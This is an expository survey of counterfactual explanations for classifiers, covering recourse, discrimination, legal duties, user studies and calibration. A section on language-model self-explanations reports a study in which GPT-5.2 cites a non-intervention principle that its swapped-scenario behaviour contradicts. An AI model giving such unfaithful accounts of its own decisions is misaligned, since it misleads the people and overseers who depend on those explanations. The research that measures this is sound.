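For photographs, designers can't write down rules for which combinations of pixels are possible, so they use generative models, which learn from many images to produce new ones. Most recent methods use diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture by removing the noise in many steps. DiME uses the classifier's gradients to steer these steps towards the desired class. But the classifier was trained on clean images, so DiME must repeatedly finish removing the noise from the picture before computing the gradients, which is slow. FastDiME estimates the clean picture in one step, which is quicker but less accurate. ACE starts with an adversarial change and uses a diffusion model to make it look natural.

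*FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids the long sequence of steps. It mixes the photograph with noise in a ratio of 60 to 40, and a second network predicts a clean picture from the mixture in one step. FiRe uses the classifier's gradients to adjust the mixture and repeats the process up to 15 times. It allows changes only around the pixels that most affect the desired class, and stops when that class reaches a probability of 0.85.

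On photographs of faces, where the aim was to change whether a classifier detected a smile, the results were:

| Method | Difference from real photographs (FID) | Classifications changed |
|---|---|---|
| DiME | 3.17 | 97.2% |
| ACE | 1.27 | 97.6% |
| MaskDiME | 0.71 | 100% |
| FiRe | 0.69 | 100% |

FID compares two sets of images using a neural network's embeddings, and lower values mean greater similarity. MaskDiME is a recent variant of DiME that limits edits to relevant areas. FiRe is barely better than MaskDiME on these measures but about three times as fast, producing 1,000 counterfactuals in 6.4 minutes. But it first needs its own generative model, which took 20.4 hours to train on four graphics processors.

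The amount of noise determines how much FiRe can change. On larger photographs of faces, 20% noise left too much of the original intact, and only 87.3% of classifications changed. With 40% noise, 99.9% changed and the FID was 1.98. With 80% noise, the same share changed, but the FID rose to 12.6.

Generative models make it harder to tell what the classifier contributed to a picture. To produce recognisable edits, some earlier methods also used a second classifier, trained to resist adversarial changes. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025) removes the second classifier but still needs a diffusion model to make the edits look natural. Such a model could hide a fault that an adversarial change would expose. If a classifier identified birds by traces of JPEG compression, as in Hoffmann and colleagues' experiment, a generative model might smooth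 those traces away and alter the bird's plumage instead, so the user would see a convincing bird of another species and no sign of the compression.

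## What a counterfactual reveals and what it cannot promise

Suppose the bank tells P that an income of 50.1 would have led to approval. If this is true, P knows that the classifier approves an applicant with an income of 50.1 and a debt of 15, and that the decision boundary lies somewhere between that point and P's own. If it is also the nearest counterfactual, no smaller change would have worked, by the bank's measure of distance. P doesn't learn how the classifier weighs income against debt, what other features it uses, or whether the refusal was a mistake.

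P also doesn't learn what happens at incomes above 50.1. The loan formula would approve all of them, but *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) points out that in other models, raising a value can help an applicant up to a point and then hurt them. A model might favour borrowers who have spent two to four years in their job over those who have stayed for five or more, so a refused applicant who stayed on to gain experience could stay too long and lose the advantage.

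People may also miss the target slightly. *Generating robust counterfactual explanations* (2023) describes someone who needs a raise of $200, gets $199 or $201, and may still not get the loan. One measure of this risk is the recourse invalidation rate, the probability that small random changes to a counterfactual alter its predicted class. If P aims for 50.1 and is equally likely to end up anywhere within 1 of it, the rate is 45%. Aiming for 51 reduces the rate to zero, but P then needs a larger raise.

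### Evidence that a classifier uses race

A counterfactual that changes someone's race is evidence that the classifier uses race. Suppose a bank's classifier refuses an applicant, and the nearest counterfactual has a different race and a higher income. Restoring the original race while keeping the higher income gives a point closer to the applicant. The classifier must refuse that point, because no closer point than the counterfactual is approved. This point and the counterfactual differ only in race but get different decisions. The argument requires a distance that grows with every changed feature and a search that has found the true minimum. If the search may have stopped early, the bank can restore the race and run the classifier again.

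A counterfactual that leaves an attribute unchanged does not show that the decision ignores that attribute because, as Wachter and colleagues point out, a counterfactual describes only some of the facts on which a decision depends. Suppose the bank's formula also subtracted 0.5 from the score of every black applicant, and P is black. P's score would then be −1.5. P could get the loan by raising income to just over 55, a MAD distance of 1.5. Changing race and raising income to just over 50 would also work, but the distance would be 2 if a change of race counts as 1, as it does in DiCE. The nearest counterfactual would therefore leave race unchanged, even though a white applicant with the same debt would need an income of only just over 50. The law-school network's counterfactuals for white students likewise left race unchanged, although its predictions depended on race.

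A bank may exclude race from the search for counterfactuals because applicants can't change it. This makes sense if the explanation is meant as advice, but the explanation then can't expose racial discrimination, even if the model discriminates. Barocas and colleagues warn that such explanations could mislead people into believing that the outcome was under their control.

Changing race alone and comparing the probabilities is more informative. In the example, P's probability of approval would rise from 0.18 to 0.27, which shows that race affects the classifier's estimate even though it refuses P either way. Wachter and colleagues add that dependence on race doesn't by itself prove illegal discrimination, and that large-scale statistical analysis is probably a better way to find systematic bias than explanations of individual decisions.

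### The bank's choice of reason

Under the original formula, P could get the loan with more income, less debt or a mixture of the two. All three counterfactuals are true and equally close, so the bank can choose which to disclose. Barocas and colleagues argue that this gives lenders a new kind of power over the people they refuse. For example, a lender that also sets the interest rate could choose the counterfactual that leads to its most profitable loan. An applicant who wants only a cheap loan would then learn nothing about how to get one, and might assume the expensive loan was the only one available.

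US credit law requires lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal, and in practice they give no more than four. Official guidance suggests finding the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average, either for all applicants or for those who only just passed. This can produce a different reason from a counterfactual. Compared with the approved cases C and D, Q has a high income and falls short only on debt, so the reason would be debt. A counterfactual could equally well be that Q would have been approved with an income of just over 100.

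Showing several counterfactuals gives the applicant back some of the choice, but it also reveals more of the model. P's first two options lie almost exactly on the boundary, at an income of 50 with a debt of 15 and an income of 40 with a debt of 10. A competitor who knew the boundary was a straight line could work out from these two points that it is income = 20 + 2 × debt. A more complex model would take many more points to reconstruct, but Barocas and colleagues doubt that firms will adopt explanations that fail to protect their intellectual property.

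The bank could instead try to choose the most useful counterfactual for each person. To do this well, it would need to know about P's health, family and plans, which P might reasonably not want to share with a lender.

### Changing an input and acting in the world

A counterfactual changes some inputs and holds the rest fixed, but people often can't change one input without affecting another. Barocas and colleagues describe a lending model that uses income and time in the current job. An applicant who moves to a better-paid job raises their income but resets their time in the job, and may still not get the loan. If they wait for a raise instead, both inputs improve, and they may need a smaller raise than the counterfactual stated.

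In the loan model, a higher income could change P's debt in either direction:

| Effect of extra income on debt | Income P needs | Debt at that income |
|---|---|---|
| None | just over 50 | 15 |
| P uses half of the extra income to repay debt | just over 45 | just under 12.5 |
| P borrows half as much as the extra income | no income is enough | not applicable |

The last row might describe a better-paid job that requires a car bought on credit. Each extra thousand of income adds 0.1 to P's score, but the 500 of debt that comes with it subtracts 0.1, so the score doesn't change. P could follow the bank's advice exactly, reach an income of 50.1 and still not get the loan.

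Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) argue in *Algorithmic Recourse* that advice should recommend actions rather than describe the feature values a person needs to reach. They represent the world with a structural causal model, a set of equations that state how each feature results from its causes. An action replaces one feature's equation with a chosen value and leaves the other equations unchanged. Their method looks for the action that takes the least effort and would lead the classifier to give the desired decision.

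For the second row of the table, suppose that debt = u − 0.5 × income, where u stands for everything else that affects P's debt. The calculation has three steps:

1. Work out u from P's actual figures: 15 = u − 20, so u = 35.
2. Set income to the value under consideration, such as 45.
3. Compute the new debt: 35 − 22.5 = 12.5.

This point is exactly on the boundary, so slightly more income is enough. A counterfactual that changes only debt is still reliable here, because debt doesn't affect income. Karimi and colleagues prove that, in general, making the changes in a counterfactual is certain to produce the predicted result only if the changed features don't affect any others.

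A test of the idea used German credit data. For a 32-year-old man who wanted to borrow $1,938, the nearest counterfactual was being six years older. The easiest intervention was to wait one year and ask for $800 less, which also shortened the predicted repayment period from 24 months to 22. For 50 people whom the classifiers rated as risky, the changes named by counterfactuals took on average 39% more effort than the easiest interventions with one classifier and 65% more with another.

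These savings depend on the causal model being right. Karimi and colleagues assumed which features affect which, then estimated the size of each effect by linear regression. They also measured the effort of a change as a share of the feature's range, which may not match the effort a person actually has to make. A bank rarely knows how a raise would affect a particular customer's debts, and the table shows that a wrong assumption about this can make good advice useless.

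### Advice that a new model no longer honours

P may need a year to raise the extra income, and by then the bank may have retrained its classifier. If the constant in the formula rose from 2 to 2.3, an income of 50.1 would give P a score of −0.29, and the bank would refuse the loan again. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies in which retraining made such advice invalid, sometimes even when the training data had stayed the same.

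Robust recourse addresses this problem by recommending a change that would still work if the model moved within some limit. If the bank expects the constant to stay below 2.3, it can advise P to reach an income of 53. The extra 3 protects P against a change in the model, but is unnecessary if the model stays the same. The advice can still fail if the model moves further than the bank expected.

König and colleagues add that advice can cause the model to change. In their example, a company screens applicants for programming jobs and has learned that good candidates tend to have either a master's degree or a lot of activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The company could advise rejected applicants to get the degree or increase their GitHub activity, but software can generate that activity automatically.

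Suppose 80 of 100 past applicants with high activity were qualified, and the company invites people from groups in which at least 60% are qualified. Another 100 applicants, 20 of them qualified, follow the advice and install the software. Now only 100 of the 200 applicants with high activity are qualified, so the retrained model rejects them all. The advice didn't help the people who followed it, and it harmed the programmers whose activity was genuine. Advising people to get a degree is safer because studying makes them better qualified, so a degree can still indicate ability.

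In general, following advice may make it invalid if the advice targets features that are effects of being qualified rather than causes. Ordinary counterfactuals and the interventions of Karimi and colleagues can both target such features, because they aim to change the prediction. In König and colleagues' experiments, both often became invalid after the model was retrained. A third method, which recommends the easiest action likely to make the person qualified, remained valid in a wide range of simulated settings. For the bank, this would mean advising P on how to become better able to repay. But the method also needs causal knowledge, and its advice may be harder for the applicant to follow.

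A legal remedy would avoid these technical difficulties. According to Barocas and colleagues, Wachter and colleagues have argued that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise, so that anyone who made the stated change would get the loan even if the model had since changed. This would protect applicants well, but the bank would have to lend to some people who were likely to default according to its newer model. It might respond by giving vaguer or more demanding advice.

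### Language models' counterfactuals for their own decisions

If the classifier is a language model, the bank can ask it what would have changed its decision. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested whether such answers are correct. They gave seven models three prediction tasks, on income, house prices and heart disease, with two to four features each. They ran the models on every possible combination of values, between 1,600 and 1,936 per task, so they knew the true nearest counterfactual for each case. They then asked each model for a counterfactual and gave it the altered case in a new conversation.

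When the researchers simply asked for a counterfactual, the answers usually changed the prediction but altered the input much more than necessary. OpenAI's o3 changed the prediction in every case. The table gives its average excess distance, which is how much further its answer was from the original input than the nearest counterfactual was, as a share of the largest distance possible in the task.

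| Task | Excess distance | Exactly the nearest | Exactly the nearest when asked for the smallest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.16 | 4.3% | 26.2% |
| House price | 0.42 | 0% | 23.9% |
| Heart disease | 0.50 | 0% | 17.5% |

To get a house valued above $1.5 million, o3 chose the largest house available, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors, in 46% of cases. This answer is true but reveals almost nothing about where the decision boundary lies. When the researchers asked for the smallest change, the models tended to change too little. On the income task, the average share of answers that altered the prediction fell from 97% to 36%. An applicant who acted on one of the other answers would still have received the same prediction.

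Mayne and colleagues looked for the cause of these results. Poor arithmetic can't explain them, because o3 always identified the closest of four cases in a separate test. Unstable predictions can't explain much either. When the researchers reworded the income task 50 times for one model, 91% of its failed counterfactuals failed under every wording. They also read 30 reasoning traces from another model, which never tried to predict its own answer and often referred to the classifier as if it were a separate system. Instructing that model to predict its own answer raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better, although the more capable models in the experiment had no clear advantage.

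*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on short texts and found that larger models were more successful at changing their own predictions. On film reviews, the smallest Llama model succeeded with 4% of its edits and the largest with 89%. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because the study measured how much of the original text each edit preserved and had no way to find the smallest edit that would have worked. When a model was asked to list the decisive words first, its edits were smaller and closer to the evidence that people had marked, which made its explanations look more reasonable. The explanations didn't become more faithful, because the edits were not consistently better at changing the prediction.

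Free-form explanations seem to contain more useful information. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), Mayne, Kang and colleagues asked 18 models to explain their decisions, then had other models predict what each would decide in a similar case. The explanations reduced prediction errors by 11% to 37%, but 5% to 15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue and explained that it was following a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

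In the same experiments, models' explanations of themselves were more useful than explanations by other models, even stronger ones, which suggests some self-knowledge. But Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, trained models to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change their own behaviour, and found no sign of self-knowledge. The models improved, but a second model trained on the same data predicted the first one's behaviour equally well.

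As Karvonen and colleagues note, anyone with access to a model can edit the input and see what the model does, instead of predicting it. In one case, a model wrongly described the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. After the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake once in 30. A bank could check a language model's counterfactuals in the same way before sending them to applicants. This would catch false counterfactuals, but finding the nearest one could take very many trials.

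### The Court of Justice on explaining a credit score

In 2017, Wachter and colleagues wrote that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, contained no legally binding right to an explanation. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has since found one in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. The information the agency later gave her suggested that her credit standing was very good, and mentioned only that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting".

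The judges held that a person subject to such a decision has "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system reached the result. The explanation must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", and it must be concise and intelligible. Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard (paragraph 59). The Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell the woman to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result (paragraph 62).

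This comes close to endorsing counterfactual explanations, but the judges left the decision to the national court and offered the approach only as one possibility. They also didn't specify how many variations a company must disclose, or who chooses them. Paragraph 61 requires that people be able to understand which of their data the system used, and a single counterfactual might not meet that requirement. If the bank told P only that an income of 50.1 would have been enough, P wouldn't know that debt had counted at all.

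A company can't refuse to give an explanation just by claiming it would reveal a trade secret. It must show the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the interests in each case. The judgment therefore rules out an Austrian provision that generally denied access when a trade secret was at stake.

The judgment doesn't address whether the suggested change must be one the person can make, or whether the company must honour it after retraining its model. It also concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, so it doesn't settle what duties the bank has to P if a loan officer reviews the classifier's refusals and can overrule them.

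## Experiments on whether counterfactuals help people understand a model

The Court of Justice requires explanations to be intelligible, but researchers have put far more work into generating counterfactuals than into testing whether people understand them. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) cites a review of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations, of which only 21% included any test with users.

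### Learning how an app judges drink-driving

Warren and colleagues asked 127 people to learn how a simulated app, SafeLimit, decides whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app applies a standard formula to five features: units of alcohol, body weight, length of the drinking session, gender, and whether the person's stomach is full. In the training phase, participants judged 40 people and saw the app's answer after each judgment. The counterfactual group also read, for example, that John would have been under the limit with 3 units instead of 4. The causal group read "John is over the limit because he drank 4 units", and the control group read only that John was over the limit. In the testing phase, everyone judged 40 new people without seeing answers or explanations.

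Afterwards, participants rated their satisfaction with the explanations and their trust in the app. Each rating is the sum of eight answers from 1 to 5, so it can range from 8 to 40.

| | Counterfactual | Causal | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions, both phases | 63.6% | 61.4% | 59.0% |
| Satisfaction | 27.83 | 22.79 | 25.86 |
| Trust | 26.15 | 20.21 | 23.12 |

The counterfactual group predicted the app's decisions better than the control group (p = 0.003), but only by 4.6 percentage points, or about two more correct answers out of 40. The causal group didn't differ significantly from either group. Half of the cases were over the limit, so someone who always answered "over" would have scored 50%. People learned rather little about the formula even after dozens of examples, whichever explanation they read.

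Participants' accuracy depended more on the kind of feature than on the kind of explanation. For each test case, the researchers named one feature for participants to consider, such as weight. Accuracy was highest for gender, followed by stomach fullness. It rose between training and testing for these two features, but not for units, weight or duration. Gender and stomach fullness had two values each, whereas the cases included 36 different weights and 60 different durations. The rise was similar with and without explanations, so it probably came from practice.

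Warren and colleagues therefore recommend building counterfactuals around categorical features when the alternatives would work equally well. This advice doesn't help the bank with P, because income and debt are both continuous. It could also favour features that applicants can't change, such as gender or race.

### Higher ratings without better predictions

The three groups ranked in a different order on the ratings than on prediction accuracy. People given counterfactuals reported more satisfaction (p = 0.002) and trust (p < 0.001) than people given causal explanations, although the two groups predicted the app's decisions about equally well. Neither group differed significantly from the control group on either rating. The causal group's predictions were, if anything, slightly better than the control group's, but a designer who saw only the ratings might conclude that a causal explanation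 is worse than none. The researchers suggest that people rated counterfactuals higher because they give a new number, whereas "Because he drank 4 units" repeats one that people have already seen.

In *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, Celar and Byrne (2023) used a similar procedure in four experiments on familiar and unfamiliar topics. Byrne reports in *Imaginative Thought* (2026), a review of research on counterfactual thinking, that people in such studies rate counterfactuals as more helpful than matching causal explanations, but causal explanations improve their predictions just as much.

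An experiment with medical images gave a stronger result. In *GANterfactual* (2022), people without medical training predicted whether a neural network would detect pneumonia. Some saw counterfactual images, while others saw explanations from LIME or LRP, which highlight the influential areas of the original image. The counterfactual group's predictions were more accurate by about 1.5 standard deviations. An altered image shows what the network would classify as healthy, which may be easier to learn from than a highlighted patch. But the experiment had no group without explanations, so part of the gap could have come from the highlights confusing people.

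### One counterfactual for a group of cases

Users may miss the pattern across cases if each counterfactual gives a different threshold. Dairy farmers raised this problem in focus groups about a model that predicts udder infections, because several similar cows could each get a different counterfactual. In *Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI*, Warren, Keane and colleagues (2023) responded with group counterfactuals, which give every case in a group the same target values.

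Their method starts with five similar cases that the classifier puts in the same class. It uses DiCE to find a counterfactual for each and identifies the features that change most often. It then takes values of those features from real cases in the other class, substitutes them into all five cases, and keeps the values that change the most predictions. For the loan model, P and past case A would each need an income of just over 50, and past case B would need just over 60. An income of 61 would be enough for all three. A single figure is easier to remember, but this one overstates what P needs by almost 11.

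In the experiment, 207 people learned to predict the output of a classifier trained on census incomes, again with a training phase and a testing phase. One group of participants read individual counterfactuals, another read group counterfactuals, and a third read group counterfactuals with a hint that the person being classified belonged to a group with similar characteristics.

| | Individual | Group | Group with hint |
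|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions when tested | 81.6% | 83.9% | 83.2% |
| Satisfaction (8 to 40) | 26.6 | 25.8 | 28.5 |
| Trust (8 to 40) | 24.3 | 24.8 | 25.9 |

The type of explanation had no significant effect on any of these measures (for accuracy, p = 0.84). The paper still reports "modest but definite improvements", based on a test for a rising trend from the first group to the third. That interpretation is generous, because accuracy was slightly lower with the hint than without it, and satisfaction was lower with group counterfactuals than with individual ones.

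Group counterfactuals may have a benefit that this experiment couldn't detect. Participants already answered correctly about 80% of the time during training, which left little room for improvement. The researchers also shuffled the cases, so members of the same group rarely appeared together. People tended to do better on groups whose members appeared closer together, but there were only eight groups, and even the strongest correlation (−0.69) could be due to chance.

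### Ranges instead of single values

An interval counterfactual gives a range for each feature, such that every combination of values within the ranges leads to the desired output. For P, the ranges could be 51 to 56 for income and 13 to 15 for debt. The classifier approves even the least favourable combination, an income of 51 and a debt of 15, which scores 0.1, so it approves every other combination within the ranges. P then knows there is some room for error, though the explanation doesn't cover incomes above 56.

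Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, compared interval counterfactuals with point counterfactuals (which give single values), feature importance scores and no explanation. The 236 participants estimated house prices in three stages:

1. For 20 houses, they saw the features, the AI's prediction and any explanation, then estimated the true price.
2. For another 20, they saw only the features, then estimated both the true price and the AI's prediction.
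3. For 30 more, they saw the features and chose whether the AI or they themselves should estimate the price.

In the first stage, people with interval counterfactuals made smaller errors than people without explanations (p < 0.05). Point counterfactuals also seemed to reduce errors, but the effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.079). In the second stage, no format improved people's estimates of the AI's prediction or of the true price. In the third stage, the interval group chose the AI more often than the control group did (p < 0.01), while the other two groups did not. This difference disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten features, because every group then chose the AI for most houses.

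According to the abstract, the results clearly show that intervals are better than the other formats, but the discussion section reports no significant differences between the types of explanation. The difference from the control group was significant for intervals and narrowly missed significance for point counterfactuals, which doesn't show that intervals are better than point counterfactuals. The abstract also describes a within-subjects design, in which each person would try every format, but the methods section describes random assignment to one of four groups. If the methods section is right, each group had only about 59 participants, and differences between people would make small effects hard to detect.

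Röber and colleagues interpret the smaller errors in the first stage as better understanding of the model. The second stage makes this doubtful, because people who understood the model better should have been better at predicting its output. Participants may instead have kept their estimates closer to the AI's prediction when they could see it, which would reduce errors if the prediction was usually better than their own guess.

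The increase in reliance is also hard to interpret. People generally made larger errors when they chose themselves than when they chose the AI, so choosing the AI more often probably helped on average. But the researchers didn't vary the model's accuracy, and they acknowledge that an experiment would need to do that to show whether the extra reliance was appropriate.

### A game about feeding aliens

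P would use a counterfactual to get a loan rather than to predict a classifier's decisions about other people. *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022) tests something closer to the first use, with a game in which players learn by acting. They look after a pack of aliens and choose how many leaves of each of five plants to feed them, from zero to six. This gives 16,807 possible meals, and a model predicts how much each one will make the pack grow or shrink. Nobody knows beforehand what aliens eat, so differences in expertise can't affect the results.

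Players made 12 feeding decisions. After every two, they reviewed those meals, and one group also saw counterfactuals, meals that would have made the pack grow more. In the first experiment, the pack grew faster with more leaves of one plant, up to five, but only if the meal also contained one or two leaves of a second plant and at least four of a third. Players without counterfactuals learned so little that the researchers ran a second experiment with a simpler rule that left out the third plant. Each experiment had 45 recruits. Overall, counterfactuals helped players do better in the game, and players found them more usable than the review of past meals alone.

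These results are encouraging for recourse, but they are weaker evidence that players understood the model. A counterfactual in this game shows a better meal, so a player can copy it in the next round and gain aliens without working out the rule.

In a related study with the same game, Kuhl and colleagues found that counterfactuals constrained to be realistic could be less useful to players than the closest ones. This raises doubts about methods such as FACE, which accept a larger change to make the result more realistic. But realism may matter more for loan applicants, who can't change their circumstances as freely as players could choose the aliens' meals.

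### What makes people satisfied with a counterfactual

Developers usually compare counterfactual methods by computed measures, such as how far a counterfactual is from the original case and how many features it changes. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) compared seven such measures with ratings by 167 people. Participants rated 85 counterfactuals about poisonous mushrooms, obesity and heart disease, all produced by Van Looveren and Klaise's prototype method. They rated accuracy, understandability, plausibility, detail and satisfaction, and the researchers averaged the five ratings.

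Across all 85 counterfactuals, only the trust score of the changed input was significantly related to the average rating. The correlation was 0.31, which would account for about 9% of the variation in ratings. The other six measures had correlations below 0.1 in size. Combining the measures didn't help much either, as most combinations predicted ratings less well than guessing the average.

The results also differed by topic. For mushrooms, ratings correlated negatively with the number and size of the changes, which the researchers interpret as a preference for small changes. For obesity, several correlations were positive, which they interpret as a preference for fuller explanations. There was no clear pattern for heart disease. These interpretations are uncertain because the answers ran from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", and the paper doesn't mention reversing the scale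 before the analysis. If the researchers didn't reverse it, a positive correlation would mean worse ratings. With only 25 to 30 counterfactuals per topic, the study could also reliably detect only large correlations.

One reason for the mismatch is that people have their own view of how hard a change would be. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study in which 20 people preferred the counterfactual ranked best by the distance measure only 64% of the time.

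*Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (Domnich, Veski and colleagues, 2025) uses data in which 206 people rated 30 counterfactuals for overall satisfaction and seven other qualities. The seven ratings explained about 76% of the variation in satisfaction. The strongest predictors were feasibility, meaning how realistic the suggested changes were, and trust, meaning the belief that those changes would produce the promised outcome. The other five qualities alone explained 58%.

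The high percentages are weaker evidence than they appear, because the same people gave all the ratings at the same time. Someone who liked an explanation probably rated it highly on everything, and the ratings for most of the qualities were positively correlated. The study also did not test whether participants understood a model or whether the suggested changes would have worked, so a false counterfactual that was stated confidently could have scored well on trust.

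The importance of feasibility also makes it risky to design counterfactuals for user satisfaction. A counterfactual that changes only an applicant's race is useful evidence of discrimination, but the applicant can't act on it. Domnich and colleagues found that every scenario with a low fairness rating also had low satisfaction. A bank that chose explanations by their satisfaction ratings could hide the ones that expose unfair treatment.

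### Counterfactuals from a chatbot

A chatbot can answer questions about a counterfactual and replace one that a person finds impractical. Bhattacharya, Vanherwegen and Verbert (2025), in *Show Me How*, built such a chatbot for people at risk of heart disease. In their system, DiCE generates counterfactuals that change only factors a patient can influence, such as weight. The language model GPT-4 Turbo then checks whether the suggestions are practical and discusses them with the user.

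Thirty-four volunteers took the role of patients and attempted three tasks. Of these volunteers, 82% identified the main reason for a risk score, 94% found ways to lower it, and 88% worked out the effect of a particular change, such as drinking less alcohol. They could use the chatbot throughout, so these figures measure how easily they got answers from it rather than what they had learned about the model. No group used counterfactuals without the chatbot, so the study can't show how much the conversation added.

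The 20 participants who had used chatbots before scored about 19% higher than the 14 novices (p = 0.006). They asked more follow-up questions, and 65% of them used the charts to check the chatbot's recommendations, compared with 29% of the novices. Yet novices trusted the chatbot about as much as the experienced participants did. One novice explained that nothing had given them a reason to mistrust it. Bhattacharya and colleagues see signs of overreliance in this behaviour, but they didn't measure overreliance.

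### Why satisfaction, prediction and decisions come apart

P may be satisfied to hear that an income of 50.1 would have been enough, because this is clear and suggests what to do next. The statement is less useful to a loan officer who wants to predict the classifier's decision on someone with an income of 70 and a debt of 20, because that person has more income than P but also more debt.

If the officer also saw P's other simple counterfactual, a debt of just under 10, she could work out the boundary as a competitor might. But she would have to compare the two counterfactuals, do the arithmetic and assume the boundary is a straight line. People in the SafeLimit experiment had five features to consider and read about only one at a time, so it isn't surprising that their predictions improved so little.

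Even an officer who could predict every decision wouldn't necessarily notice which ones were wrong. Neither experiment by Warren and her colleagues tested whether participants could spot errors. In the SafeLimit study, the app's answer always counted as correct. In the census study, the researchers used only cases that the classifier had got right, so participants could have done well by learning about incomes rather than about the classifier.

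A counterfactual can also change people's decisions without giving them a good reason to do so. Byrne describes experiments in which people chose between two responses to a disease that threatened 600 lives. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. When an AI recommended the option they had rejected, about a fifth to a quarter of participants switched to it. When the AI added that previous outcomes would have been worse with the participant's choice, between a third and nearly a half switched. A matching causal explanation had no such effect. Both options save 200 lives on average, so the people who switched were not correcting a mistake. A counterfactual might just as easily persuade a loan officer to accept a refusal she had been right to question.

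## Scores that estimate whether one prediction is reliable

A loan officer can't use a counterfactual to judge how likely a refusal is to be wrong. She could look at the classifier's confidence, which is 0.73 for both P and Q. This number is useful to her if about 73% of predictions with this confidence are right, and if wrong predictions usually get lower confidence than right ones. A classifier can have either property without the other.

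### Confidence and calibration

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches the share of its predictions that are right. If 80 of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.9 are right, the gap is 0.1 and the classifier is overconfident.

Predictions rarely share the same confidence, so researchers sort them into bins, such as 0.8 to 0.9, and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error is the average size of these gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.9, of which 80 are right, and 100 with a confidence of 0.6, of which 70 are right. Its average confidence and accuracy are both 0.75, but its expected calibration error is 0.1, because overconfidence in one bin doesn't cancel out underconfidence in another.

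Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that neural networks had become worse calibrated as they became more accurate. On photographs in 100 classes, a small five-layer network was close to calibrated, while a 110-layer network was more accurate but far too confident. Guo and colleagues suggest that once a network classifies nearly all its training cases correctly, further training can still reduce its error measure by raising its confidence.

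Classifiers are no longer generally overconfident. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested newer image models and found them underconfident on familiar kinds of photograph. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right on 86.2% of photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, but had an expected calibration error of 0.094, compared with 0.038 for an older model that was right on 81.8%. A user therefore can't tell whether a displayed confidence is too high or too low unless someone has checked the classifier's confidence scores against labelled cases like the ones it will see.

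### Why recalibration rarely changes the ranking

Recalibration adjusts a classifier's confidence after training. The most common method, temperature scaling, divides the classifier's scores by a constant T before converting them into probabilities. The bank would choose T using labelled cases that weren't in the training data. If T were 2, the score of −1 that P and Q share would become −0.5, and the confidence in both refusals would fall from 0.73 to 0.62.

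The new number may be more accurate, but no choice of T can separate P from Q. With two classes, temperature scaling keeps all cases in the same order of confidence, so an officer who reviews the ten least confident predictions each day would review the same ten before and after scaling.

*Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) illustrates this with two simulated models that make identical predictions. The first model's confidence is p, the true probability that its prediction is right. The second model's confidence is 0.9 + 0.1p, so it never falls below 0.9. The first model's expected calibration error is 0.02 and the second's is 0.45, but their confidence scores are equally good at distinguishing right predictions from wrong ones. If we pick one right and one wrong prediction at random, the right one has the higher confidence 82%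 of the time with either model. This percentage is called the AUC (area under the curve), and guessing would give 50%.

With three or more classes, temperature scaling can slightly change how predictions rank by confidence. For example, if the leading class is 1 point ahead of the second and 10 ahead of the third in one case, and 1.8 points ahead of both in another, the confidences are 0.73 and 0.75. Setting T to 2 changes them to 0.62 and 0.55, so the two cases swap places. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) reports that such changes bring only small improvements. Histogram binning, another way to recalibrate, tends to make the ranking worse because it gives every prediction in a bin the same confidence, so those predictions can no longer be ranked against each other.

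Rabanser and Papernot compare a classifier's ranking of cases by confidence with a perfect ranking. If a classifier is right on 70% of cases, a perfect ranking would put all the correct ones first, and a bank could let the classifier decide 70% of applications without a mistake. If it decided 80%, the best possible accuracy would be 70/80, or 87.5%. In their tests on photographs in 100 classes, temperature scaling reduced the calibration error but left the shortfall from a perfect ranking largely unchanged. Averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks reduced the shortfall the most, since this can lower the confidence for cases on which the networks disagree.

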